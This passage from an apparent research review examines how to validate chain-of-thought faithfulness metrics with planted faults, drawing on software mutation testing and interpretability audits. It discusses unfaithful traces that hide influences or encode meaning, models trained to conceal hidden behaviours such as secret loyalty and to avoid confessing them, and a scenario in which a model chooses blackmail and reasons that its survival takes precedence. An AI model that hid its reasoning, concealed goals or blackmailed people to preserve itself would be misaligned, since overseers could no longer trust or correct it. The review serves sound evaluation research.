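A binary metric of this kind would miss a fault that raises a from 0.05 to 0.45, although the program now relies on the step much less. But it would react as strongly as possible to a rise from 0.49 to 0.51. This may help explain why binary metrics tied so often in Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark and why continuous versions usually did better.

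The jump comes from looking only at the top answer, not from yes-or-no outcomes. If the program samples its answers, the average share that stay at 96 is 1/97 + a × 96/97, which is linear in a. A continuous metric can also be nonlinear. IDS, Wang and colleagues' measure of how much the whole prediction changes, equals (96/97) × ln(1/a) for this program. It falls by about 2.3 as a rises from 0.01 to 0.1, but by only 0.1 as a rises from 0.9 to 1. IDS ranks faults correctly, but equal differences in IDS do not mean equal differences in reliance on the step.

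A researcher could run any metric that accepts such a program at several values of a and plot its score against a. Where this *calibration curve* is flat, the metric cannot distinguish between faults of different sizes. The curve also shows how large a fault must be to stand out from the noise on controls, where a = 0. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the threshold allows 5% false alarms, a metric based on the expected drop would detect a fault half the time when a is about 0.17.

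The curve applies only to this kind of blend. A program that ignores the step on half the questions and follows it on the rest has the same average drop as one with a = 0.5 on every question, and only the scores for individual questions distinguish them. The curve also doesn't fit the mixed mode of Wang and colleagues' trained models, where the near-even spread of probability gives an expected drop of about 0.98. On the curve, a drop that large would indicate almost complete reliance on the step.

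### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how much a false alarm matters. Choosing the threshold with the highest J weights a percentage point of sensitivity the same as one of specificity, which is a poor choice when unfaithful traces are rare. Suppose a stricter threshold in the example lowers sensitivity to 0.50 and raises specificity to 0.98. J falls from 0.60 to 0.48, but if 5% of traces are unfaithful, the share of flagged traces that are actually unfaithful rises from 21% to 57%.

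AUROC does not settle this either, because it averages over all thresholds. One metric might score half of the faults above every control and fail to distinguish the other half from controls. Another might give faults and controls overlapping bell-shaped score distributions. Both can have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the first detects about half of the faults and the second about 9%.

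The researcher should choose the threshold on one set of faults and controls and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise the choice will partly fit chance features of the sample. With 80 faults and 100 controls, the best of 20 independent, uninformative metrics will have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average. *Two Regimes* reports an AUROC of 0.71 for a probe at the best layer of a Llama model, but only 0.67 when the layer was chosen without using the test cases. For a Qwen model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.55.

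All the traces from one question should go into the same set, because a threshold that suits some of them will also suit the others. He and colleagues took this precaution with code, splitting their data by repository instead of by file and keeping a quarter for a final test.

### Reporting results by operator

A total score depends on how many faults the researcher makes with each operator. Suppose the 80 faults in the example are 40 replaced steps and 40 omitted steps, and the metric catches 38 of the replacements (95%) and 22 of the omissions (55%). Its total is 75%. With 10 replacements and 70 omissions, the same rates would give a total of 60%. Delcourt and colleagues found a similar spread in their judges of software diagrams, so the choice of operators can matter as much as the choice of metric.

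Reporting results separately for each operator requires more faults. With 40 omissions, the confidence interval for the 55% rate runs from 40% to 69%. A study that can't include more faults can still report the count for each operator and the lowest rate, so that readers can judge the metric on the faults they care about.

The controls and the questions also need separate results. *Two Regimes* reports an AUROC of 0.782 for a language-model judge on all the labelled traces, but 0.830 when the answer was right and 0.679 when it was wrong. The overall score was partly due to wrong answers being labelled unfaithful more often. Predicting the labels only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of about 0.70, which matched or beat every metric that did not use a judge.

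F1 scores are hard to compare between groups because they rise with the share of unfaithful traces. In Shen and colleagues' results, random guessing had an F1 of 10% for one combination of model and subject and 47% for another.

### Tuning a metric to its test

If developers keep adjusting a metric until it catches a particular set of planted faults, its score on that set is no longer evidence about other faults. This has happened in software security. *Fuzzers* are tools that feed a program many varied inputs to make it crash, and developers often tested them on LAVA-M, a set of programs with planted bugs. Each bug is triggered when part of the input equals a fixed value. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) pointed out that these bugs follow a simple pattern and that a fuzzer can find all of them.

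Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and other programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Simple techniques, such as giving the fuzzer a dictionary of likely values, worked well on the LAVA bugs. The programs also contained 50 known real bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them. A high score on the planted bugs was therefore a poor guide to finding real ones. The result does not prove that tuning fuzzers to planted bugs caused the failure, because real bugs may be harder to find.

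Detectors trained on planted bugs have the same weakness. A detector from He and colleagues was almost perfect on new bugs planted the same way as its training examples. When they replaced these with real bugs, the share it caught fell by 56%.

Developers can tune many details of a faithfulness metric, such as where to cut a trace or what to put in its place. In Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark, the filler test scored higher when it replaced the whole explanation at once. Anyone who adopts that version because of its score should test it on new pairs before quoting the higher score. A stricter test would also include faults made with an operator that the developer has never seen, and the developer should report how many versions of the metric they tried.

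## Whether catching simple faults means catching complex ones

A researcher has to know what a planted fault does, so most planted faults are simple, such as one wrong number or one added hint. The unfaithful traces that matter in practice may be more complicated. Software testers face the same problem because mutants are often simpler than real bugs. They rely on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch all simple faults also catch most complex ones.

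The argument depends on two claims. The first, which the software researcher Jeff Offutt called the *mutation coupling effect*, is that a simple fault stays detectable when it occurs alongside others. The second, which he called the *general coupling effect*, is that real bugs behave enough like simple faults for the same tests to catch both. The evidence is much better for combinations of mutants than for real bugs.

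### Combined faults in software

In 1992, Offutt tested combinations of faults by making two changes to the same program. *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs* (Bybro, 2003) gives the figures for a short program that classifies triangles. Offutt built a set of tests that killed all 951 single-change mutants, and the same set killed all but ten of the 350,982 mutants with two changes.

Two faults that are detectable separately can go undetected together only if they cancel out in the output, which testers call *masking*. Suppose a program must compute 2 × 9 − 19 modulo 97. One bug makes the product 19 instead of 18, and another makes the program subtract 20 instead of 19. Either bug alone gives a wrong answer (0 or 95), but together they give 19 − 20, which is the correct 96.

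Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017), in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, worked out how often this should happen. They split a program into two parts, so that the output of the first part is the input of the second. In the example, the first part should pass on 18 but passes on 19. To mask this error, the faulty second part has to turn 19 into exactly the answer that the correct program would have given. If the second part has n possible outputs and its fault makes it behave like a function drawn at random, then

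chance of masking = 1/n.

If a second bug turned its part of the program into a random function, the chance of it hiding the first bug would be about 1% with 97 possible outputs, but 50% with a yes-or-no output. Real bugs are not random functions. Gopinath and colleagues argue that a small bug leaves most of the second part intact, so that part's output should stay close to the wrong answer the first bug caused. They accept that this needs checking by experiment.

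*The Theory of Composite Faults* tested whether catching simple faults means catching complex ones. The study reversed past code changes in 25 open-source projects, kept the reversals that made tests fail, and combined these at random into 1,126 pairs. It found that about 99.9% of the tests that failed for the separate faults also failed for the combined ones. In one large project, where it combined up to 64 faults at a time, the figure was 99.0%.

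These percentages probably overstate how safe it is to combine faults. Two random changes to a large project usually affect different parts of it, so they have little chance to interact. The percentages are also slopes of a fitted line, so combinations that break many tests influence them most. In one small project, the average number of failing tests fell from 4.8 to 1.6 when the researchers combined the faults.

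The calculation also requires faults that fall into separate parts of the program, which is not always possible. Gopinath and colleagues describe a function that swaps two values, turning (3, 5) into (5, 3). One mistake makes it return (3, 3) and another makes it return (5, 5). With both mistakes, it returns (3, 5) unchanged. They treat the combination as a new fault because its behaviour does not follow from that of its parts.

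### Mutants and real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared sets of tests that differed only in one test, which exposed the bug. They counted the bug as coupled to a mutant if adding or strengthening this test killed at least one more mutant, as it did for 73% of the bugs.

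Code coverage explains part of the result. A test that runs new code will probably kill some mutants there, whatever the bug was. When the test that exposed the bug ran no new code, it killed at least one extra mutant in only 59% of cases. It killed two extra mutants on average, compared with 28 when the test did run new code.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis on 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google, using almost 400,000 mutants. For 70% of the bugs, the tests submitted with the fix caught a mutant that the earlier tests had missed. If developers had seen that mutant earlier, they might have written the missing test and found the bug.

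Both groups examined bugs that had no coupled mutant. For 63 of 95 such bugs in the Java programs and 23 of 50 sampled at Google, they could not think of an operator that would produce one. This implies that mutation testing cannot cover about 18% of all the Java bugs and 14% of the Google bugs. In the Java programs, this was usually because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. This is a problem for faithfulness metrics, because a model that recalls its answer has used a different procedure from the one it writes down.

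Both studies show that a test which exposes a real bug usually also kills a mutant that the other tests missed, so a surviving mutant is a useful warning. But a developer could kill that mutant with a different test that does not expose the bug, and neither study directly tests whether killing mutants is enough to catch real bugs.

Later estimates vary. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Laurent and others that again found high coupling rates, on a larger collection of bugs. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compares 32,002 mutants from 31 operators with 144 real bugs. Only 51% of the bugs had a strongly coupled mutant, and about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a bug.

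Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites that detected a real bug tended to have higher mutation scores. With coverage held equal, the chance that a suite that detected the bug outscored one that missed it ranged from 66% to 81% across the five programs. In 2018, Mike Papadakis and others objected that suite size explains much of this kind of correlation. A larger suite tends to catch more mutants and more bugs, even if catching mutants has nothing to do with catching bugs.

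Test-suite size cannot be the whole explanation. When developers exposed a bug, they sometimes added a test and sometimes strengthened an existing one, which leaves the number of tests unchanged. Just and colleagues found no significant association between adding a test and a rise in the mutation score. Size also predicted detection poorly across test generators. One generator averaged 68 tests per set and another 6,929, but the smaller sets detected the real bug slightly more often (22% against 18%). Within one generator, though, larger sets may still have higher mutation scores and detect more real bugs. Arguably, size is also not a rival explanation, since developers make a suite better at finding faults by adding good tests.

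A faithfulness metric has no equivalent of test-suite size, but how often it flags traces can have the same effect. If a study compares several metrics without subtracting their false alarms on controls, the metrics that flag the most traces will score highest on every operator, and the operators will seem to rank the metrics the same way.

### Coupling strength and overlap in deep learning

In deep learning, it is harder to say which faults are simple. Panichella and Liem note in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that changing a single neuron can have a large or small effect, depending on the neuron. Ahmed and colleagues avoided the question by comparing the inputs that detect mutants with those that detect real bugs.

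They trained five copies each of the correct network, the mutant and the network with the real bug. An input detects a fault if the correct copy classifies it correctly and the faulty copy does not. For each input, let m be the share of the five mutant copies that it detects and r the share of the five copies with the real bug. Adding up over all inputs,

coupling strength = sum of min(m, r) / sum of m

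overlap = sum of min(m, r) / sum of max(m, r).

Suppose inputs 1 to 4 always reveal a mutant and inputs 3 to 8 always reveal a real bug. Only inputs 3 and 4 reveal both. Coupling strength is 2 / 4, or 0.5, because two of the four inputs that reveal the mutant also reveal the bug. Overlap is 2 / 8, or 0.25, because two of the eight inputs that reveal at least one of them reveal both.

Coupling strength fits the coupling effect better than the measures for ordinary software do, because it measures what fraction of the tests that catch the mutant also catch the real bug. But it can be high even for a mutant that very few inputs detect. If only input 3 detected the mutant, coupling strength would be 1, but overlap would be 1/6 because five other inputs also detect the bug.

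Ahmed and colleagues applied both measures to 86 bugs from four public collections. They made some mutants by changing the data or the training code before training, and others by changing a finished network, using two settings for those changes. Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 bugs and the highest median overlap for 64. Both counts treat ties as wins for the mutants made before training, but these mutants also did clearly better in separate statistical tests on all 86 bugs.

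Even the mutants made before training did not closely resemble the bugs. Most of the operators that made them had a median coupling strength between 0.5 and about 0.6 and a median overlap of only 0.15 to 0.25. The best operators for finished networks reached about 0.5 for coupling strength and just under 0.2 for overlap. All the mutants did worse on the 19 bugs from poor training data, where overlap stayed below 0.4. This is a reason for caution when testing faithfulness metrics with planted faults, because a language model may well learn unfaithful habits from its training data.

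Some of the advantage of changing a network before training could come from the training itself. Any change to training can alter a network's answers on borderline inputs. Networks with real bugs and mutants made before training both go through altered training, unlike mutants made from a finished network, so they may fail on the same borderline inputs for unrelated reasons. The two formulas do not subtract this shared noise. One of the highest-ranked operators for coupling strength just removes the validation data, which many training scripts use only to monitor progress. Comparing the real bugs with correct networks trained from a different random starting point would show how much of the coupling is noise.

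If the advantage is real, researchers who test faithfulness metrics should prefer to train a fault into a model, as Singhal and Kumar did when they rewarded a model for using hints without mentioning them. This would take much longer than editing weights. Earlier studies that Ahmed and colleagues cite found that planting faults before training took about 60 to 150 times as long as changing a finished network.

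### Four kinds of unfaithful trace

A complex bug may consist of several simple ones, but an unfaithful trace may differ from a planted fault in kind and not only in complexity. There are at least four kinds of unfaithfulness:

- *An omitted influence*. Something affects the answer and the trace leaves it out, such as a professor's opinion in the prompt.
- *An answer fixed in advance*. The model has settled on its answer before it writes the trace, and the trace plays no part.
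- *Hidden parallel computation*. The model uses the extra computation that writing allows to work on the problem, but it does not write down the intermediate results.
- *Encoded meaning*. The exact wording of the trace carries information that the model uses and a reader cannot decode.

The table gives the expected result of four common tests on a pure case of each kind. The entries follow from how the tests work, not from experiments.

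| Kind of unfaithfulness | Added mistakes | Three dots replace the trace | Paraphrasing | Hint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted influence that acts through the trace | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the influence is the planted hint |
| Answer fixed in advance | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it only if the hint fixed the answer |
| Hidden parallel computation | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if the computation uses the hint |
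| Encoded meaning | Misses it if the mistake disturbs the code | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it only if the code conceals the hint |

Catching a simple fault is most likely to mean catching a complex one when the simple fault is an answer fixed in advance and the complex one is hidden parallel computation. The written content doesn't affect the answer in either case, so a metric that inserts mistakes into the trace should catch both. A metric that replaces the trace with three dots may catch only the fixed answer. Three dots leave almost no room for hidden computation, so the answer will probably change and the trace will pass as faithful. A row of dots as long as the trace would leave that room, and the answer might stay the same.

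A model sometimes both omits an influence from its trace and settles on its answer before writing. If a hint settles the answer before the model starts to write, the trace should fail both the hint test and the added-mistakes test. But when a hint affects the answer through the written reasoning, adding a mistake to that reasoning may change the answer. If it does, the trace will pass the added-mistakes test even though it fails the hint test. A model can also settle on its answer in advance without any hint, by recalling it.

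An answer fixed in advance doesn't depend on the trace, whereas an answer that relies on encoded meaning depends on the trace's exact words. Metrics that treat an answer as unfaithful if it stays the same when the trace is changed will therefore catch the fixed answer and miss the encoded meaning, while paraphrasing does the reverse. A metric that catches encoded meaning won't necessarily catch hidden parallel computation, because rewording the trace destroys a code but leaves the model just as much room to compute.

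The hint test is the usual way to find an omitted influence, but it checks for only one influence, the hint. It would flag a trace that conceals the hint in a code or uses it only in an unwritten computation, but it would miss anything else the trace conceals. A metric's success on omitted hints is therefore little reason to trust it with hidden computation or encoded meaning in general.

An answer fixed in advance and hidden computation are the only pair, of the six possible, that we have a clear reason to expect the same metric to catch. Even then, the metric must edit the content of the trace without changing its length. The coupling effect does not give us a reason for the other pairs, because its best evidence concerns combinations of simple faults, and none of these kinds of unfaithfulness is a combination of the others.

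### Masking in traces

Masking can also cause a faithfulness metric to miss faults. Suppose a prompt contains a professor's opinion in favour of B and a line of metadata in favour of C, the answer the model would have given without either hint. The opinion pushes the model towards B, the metadata pushes it back, and it answers C. The trace mentions neither influence, but the hint test discards the case because the answer did not change.

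Faults can also cancel out in a metric's score without cancelling out in their effect on the answer. Suppose a metric damages a trace and flags it if the probability of the answer falls by less than 0.20. If the model had mostly settled on its answer before writing the trace, the probability might fall by only 0.05, and the metric would flag the trace. If the same trace also contains a hidden code that the damage destroys, the probability might fall by 0.40, and the trace would pass despite having both faults.

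The 1/n calculation shows roughly where masking will cause the most trouble. If a second fault moved the model to a random answer, it would restore the original answer half the time on yes-or-no questions, a quarter of the time with four options, and almost never on METR's mathematics problems, which have whole-number answers. Real influences are not random, and two hints that favour opposite options will cancel more often than this. Still, questions with many possible answers are better for experiments that combine faults.

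### Several corruptions of the same traces

Experiments can show whether different corruptions give the same results. In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini put four types of error into the traces of 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 problems. In one probe, the model had to give the answer that followed from the corrupted trace and, separately, an answer worked out from scratch. By this measure, 56% of the 1,320 trials were faithful. The rate was 67% to 69% for the newest models and 35% to 42% for the smallest.

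In another probe, models had to say whether the trace contained an error. They noticed the error in only 4.1% of trials with a hint (about 54 of 1,320) and 1.5% of trials without one (about 5 of 330). The two companies' models differed on the first probe but not on this one. That is weak evidence that the probes really disagree, because detection was so rare that there was almost no room for a difference.

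Writing the traces from a template with steps labelled 1, 2 and 3 had a much larger effect. Apparent detection rose above 95%, because the task had become text matching. The way a researcher writes the trace can therefore make the same kind of error seem almost impossible to find or to miss. Similarly, Bybro argues that if every mutant crashes a program, the mutation score will be high but the tests may be poor at finding real faults.

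Saffarini's figures describe models, not metrics, and they combine four types of error, so they cannot show whether results differ by type. Differences between types can be large when researchers separate them, as Delcourt and colleagues did with software diagrams.

### Holding out an operator

A direct test would check whether results on some planted faults predict results on others:

1. Plant faults with several operators, ideally at least one for each kind of unfaithfulness, and use the same questions and controls for all of them.
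2. Set one operator aside and rank the metrics by Youden's J on the others.
3. Rank the metrics again on the operator set aside, and compare the two rankings.
4. Repeat this with each operator in turn.

With only a handful of metrics, a correlation between rankings is very imprecise. A more useful measure is how much J a researcher would lose on the operator set aside by choosing the metric with the highest J on the others. If metric A is highest on the others but scores 0.10 on the one set aside, where metric B scores 0.50, a researcher who chose A would lose 0.40.

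Combined faults allow a second check. If a metric detects one fault 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the detections are independent, it should detect a trace with both faults 80% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). A rate below 60% would suggest masking, because the second fault would have made the first harder to detect.

Success on a held-out operator would be good evidence that a metric does not depend on one kind of planted fault. It would not show that the metric catches faults that no existing operator can plant, and the studies of real bugs suggest that such faults may be common.

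Zaman and Srivastava did not run this test on Causal Diagnosticity, but their published scores allow a partial version because the same seven metrics can be ranked on each task. The rank correlations between tasks are below, excluding analogies, where many of the edits failed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Tasks compared | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 |
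|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking and object counting | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Fact-checking and multi-hop reasoning | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Object counting and multi-hop reasoning | 0.57 | −0.36 |

With seven metrics, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so none of these correlations shows that a ranking carries over from one task to another. Many of the metrics scored close to chance, so their order is partly random. The filler test's rank was more stable. It came first in five of the six rankings and second in the other.

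All three tasks use the same operator, which adds a new fact to the prompt. The filler test lost its lead when the faults were weight edits instead, so a researcher who had chosen it for its results on prompt facts would have had a metric no better than chance on object counting with Qwen.

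## Whether results on planted faults carry over to open-ended reasoning

People want to use faithfulness metrics on traces without planted faults. If planted faults are easier to detect than natural ones, a metric that misses planted faults should also miss natural ones, but one that catches them may still miss natural faults.

### From failure to failure

Zhong and colleagues built Pando, a benchmark of models trained to follow simple decision rules, and found that most interpretability methods added nothing useful on it. They argue that methods that perform poorly "even in this favorable, simplified setting" are unlikely to succeed at real audits.

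The argument works only if the planted case is easier for the method in every respect that matters, and a case that looks simple to a researcher may not be easier for the method. For example, the SAEs in Pando were trained on Gemma 2 before fine-tuning added the rules, so their failure is weak evidence about behaviour that a model already had when researchers trained its SAEs.

A method can also fail because the planted text is unnatural to the model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a language model can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal his affair. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. They wrote some by hand, copied others from different traces, and got the rest by having the model continue from the same point many times and choosing a sentence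 with the intended meaning.

The handwritten and copied sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The model's own sentences may also have raised more relevant objections, so naturalness may not explain the whole difference.

A metric that fails on planted faults may still work well on sentences that models write themselves. Suppose a researcher inserts a handwritten objection as a planted influence and tests a metric that measures how much each sentence changes the outcome. If the model carries on as before, the metric gives the objection a score near zero, and the researcher records a miss. Before concluding that the metric will also fail on natural traces, the researcher should repeat the test with text that the model could plausibly have written.

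### Fine-tuning that leaves readable traces

Zhong and colleagues accept that success on their benchmark does not guarantee success on harder tasks. One reason is that a planted behaviour can leave marks that a natural one would not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had designed most of these kinds of model to have one unusual property, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. Minder and colleagues looked for signs of the training as follows:

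1. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training topic.
2. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.
3. They translated these differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote.

The words often revealed the training topic, and the altered models wrote text much like their training data. An agent built on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

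The likely cause is that every training example concerned the same topic, so a model could reduce its training error by representing that topic whatever it was reading. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from three models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no such marks.

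These marks could easily spoil a test of faithfulness. Suppose a researcher trains a model to hide its use of hints, then uses its traces as the faults and the original model's traces as the controls. A method that reads activations could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the fine-tuning, without detecting unfaithfulness in any particular trace. Singhal and Kumar may have found such a mark in their hint-hiding model, where two features were active on every prompt they tested. Taking the controls from the same fine-tuned model, on questions without hints, would remove this clue.

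### The same behaviour planted in different ways

The clearest evidence against inferring success from success comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted the same behaviour in several ways and measured how easily interpretability methods could find it. They used two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and three harmless behaviours:

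- believing eight false facts about baking cakes
- favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up
- mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military

They used seven training methods. Six continue training a finished model on one of three kinds of data, with or without an equal amount of unrelated text. The data are conversations that show the behaviour, documents that describe or imply it, or pairs of responses from which the model learns which to prefer. Training on these pairs is called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO).

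The seventh method, *integrated DPO*, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with some of the data changed to fit the behaviour. This is closer to how a model might learn an unwanted behaviour by accident.

With some repeats and variations, this gave 61 models. A behaviour that appears more often is probably easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. On relevant prompts, nearly all the versions showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of responses on average.

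They tested four interpretability methods. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation steering* adds the average difference in activations between the trained and original models while the model writes, as Minder and colleagues did. The other two were the logit lens and the *Jacobian lens*, a version of the logit lens corrected to work better in early layers.

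They also used *distillation*, in which a new model (the student) learns from the responses of an earlier one (the teacher). They trained 96 students, always with a different base model from the teacher's, and excluded one that wrote incoherently. The table shows how often the activation oracles led to a correct description of the behaviour:

| Models tested | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
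| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by DPO after the fact | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Testing the oracles only on directly trained models would give a success rate of about 41%, but the rate could be about 5% on other models with the same behaviour at a similar strength.

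Integrated DPO was the hardest or second-hardest version to read in almost every comparison that used oracles or steering. The main exception was the logit lens on the Italian food models. The more realistic training therefore often made the behaviour harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted even earlier in training to be even harder to find, but they have not tested this.

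There is also no simple way to make a planted behaviour hard to find. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the readable marks left by training. But in eight comparisons with activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. The ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour and the base model. Synthetic training data about submarines also produced less readable models than data taken from elsewhere.

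Training the baking models on the same data in a different order barely changed the results, so chance does not explain most of these differences. But the methods mostly failed on the baking models, which left little room for the results to vary.

The advantage of integrated DPO is less certain than the overall variation. For the Italian food behaviour, the integrated version learned from rewritten responses in OLMo's original data, while the other versions learned from new examples. The source of the data can change the results by itself, so it may account for some of the advantage.

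The study also cannot show whether the best method on one kind of model would be best on another, because it scored the methods on different scales. It tested whether methods could find a behaviour, not whether a trace was faithful. Even so, it is strong evidence that a success rate on planted cases depends on how researchers planted them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found something similar in much larger models. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

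On one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, interpretability tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, average success stayed at about 34%. The best tool used another language model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. It raised overall success from 35.5% to 58.0%, but most of the gain came from the document-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviours, so differences in strength may explain part of the gap.

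They also found that some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent rarely used the tool, and sometimes it failed to separate useful output from noise. A faithfulness metric could also do well when tested alone but fail to help a monitor that has to interpret its scores.

### What changes in open-ended reasoning

In the arithmetic task, the researcher knows which answer each way of reasoning would give, but there is no such answer key for a decision about how to respond to a threat.

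Macar and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model sort responses to the blackmail scenario into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. For each sentence in a trace, they generated the rest 100 times and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the mix of categories with and without the sentence. With two possible outcomes, moving one from 70% to 72% gives a divergence of about 0.001.

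Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that set out a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mainly rationalisations. That may be right, but the experiment shows only that writing these statements made little difference. The prompt might already have made the model act to preserve itself, in which case the statements would be accurate reports of a motive that did not need to be written down.

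In open-ended reasoning, an answer often has several causes, each of which could produce it alone. Removing one then leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model was using it.

An influence can also be spread across a whole trace. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a model had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. As they copied more sentences, the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change.

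Some of that rise was inevitable, because every trace they copied ended in the hinted answer. Copying traces that reached the same answer without a hint would show how much of the rise the hint caused. They also found that the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. A metric that removes one sentence at a time could easily miss this kind of influence.

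Length causes another difficulty. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in mathematical reasoning by its *advantage*:

advantage = chance of reaching the same final answer after the step − chance before it

They estimated each chance by generating the rest of the trace 50 times. In one geometry problem, a step that found an error in a point's position raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Another step, also about checking for an error, had an advantage of zero.

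They called a step consequential if they could be confident it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps from a small Qwen3 model met this standard. The share was even lower in the model's reasoning mode, where traces can have more than 1,000 steps. A researcher who alters a random step will therefore usually pick one that made no measurable difference.

Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating part of a logical formula. If the model was certain to get that part right, writing down the value has no advantage, but a wrong value could still change the answer. A metric that inserts errors and a metric that measures advantage can therefore give different results for the same step without either being wrong.

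After a step is deleted, the model can write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues measured this by regenerating the text repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. Statements about survival disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, while plans took more.

### Steps that matter only on hard tasks

Planted faults are often easiest to make on simple problems, but models may not need their written steps there. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by changing one step in a correct trace, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 then gave a wrong answer:

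| Questions | Usual accuracy | Wrong answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic and general knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The effect of difficulty is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two people checked a random sample and judged that the model had followed the error in 0%, 15% and 24% of cases on the three sets. The largest correction was on the hard problems, where automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong.

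The kinds of error also differed between the sets, so Jia and Mu compared the effect of changing a number in both. This led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school problems and 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic. They attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error.

The type of error can still matter. On the same multi-step arithmetic, errors written as text, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer is right, succeeded only 18.6% of the time. The 98.8% is also a share of only the variation that the model explained.

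Difficulty depends on the model too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed errors more often on each. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed them in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, although it was less accurate than Gemma. Jia and Mu attribute the low rate to the model's tendency to check its own work.

Du and colleagues found the same general pattern without inserting any errors. Responses to easier mathematics problems were less likely to contain a consequential step, while responses to hard competition problems almost always had at least one.

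Given these results, a metric based on added mistakes will label nearly every school arithmetic trace unfaithful, so it will catch nearly every fault planted there but also raise many false alarms on any faithful controls. On harder problems, it will flag fewer of both the planted faults and the controls. Its sensitivity and specificity on easy problems are therefore a poor guide to its performance on hard ones.

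### When the test changes the reasoning

A language model reads the altered trace and may respond to the alteration itself, whereas testing a computer program does not normally change how the program works.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model added three-digit numbers in stages. For 111 + 435, its trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed one digit in the second addition, from 511 + 30 to 611 + 30. A model that uses the written number should then write 641.

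Across 256 problems, the model wrote the sum that followed from the altered number only 21.1% of the time. Someone using an added-mistakes test would conclude that the model mostly ignored this step. When the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on different problems that had no altered step, the rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns recorded on problems that had an altered step, the rate was 14.7%, so forcing the attention was not enough by itself to cause the increase.

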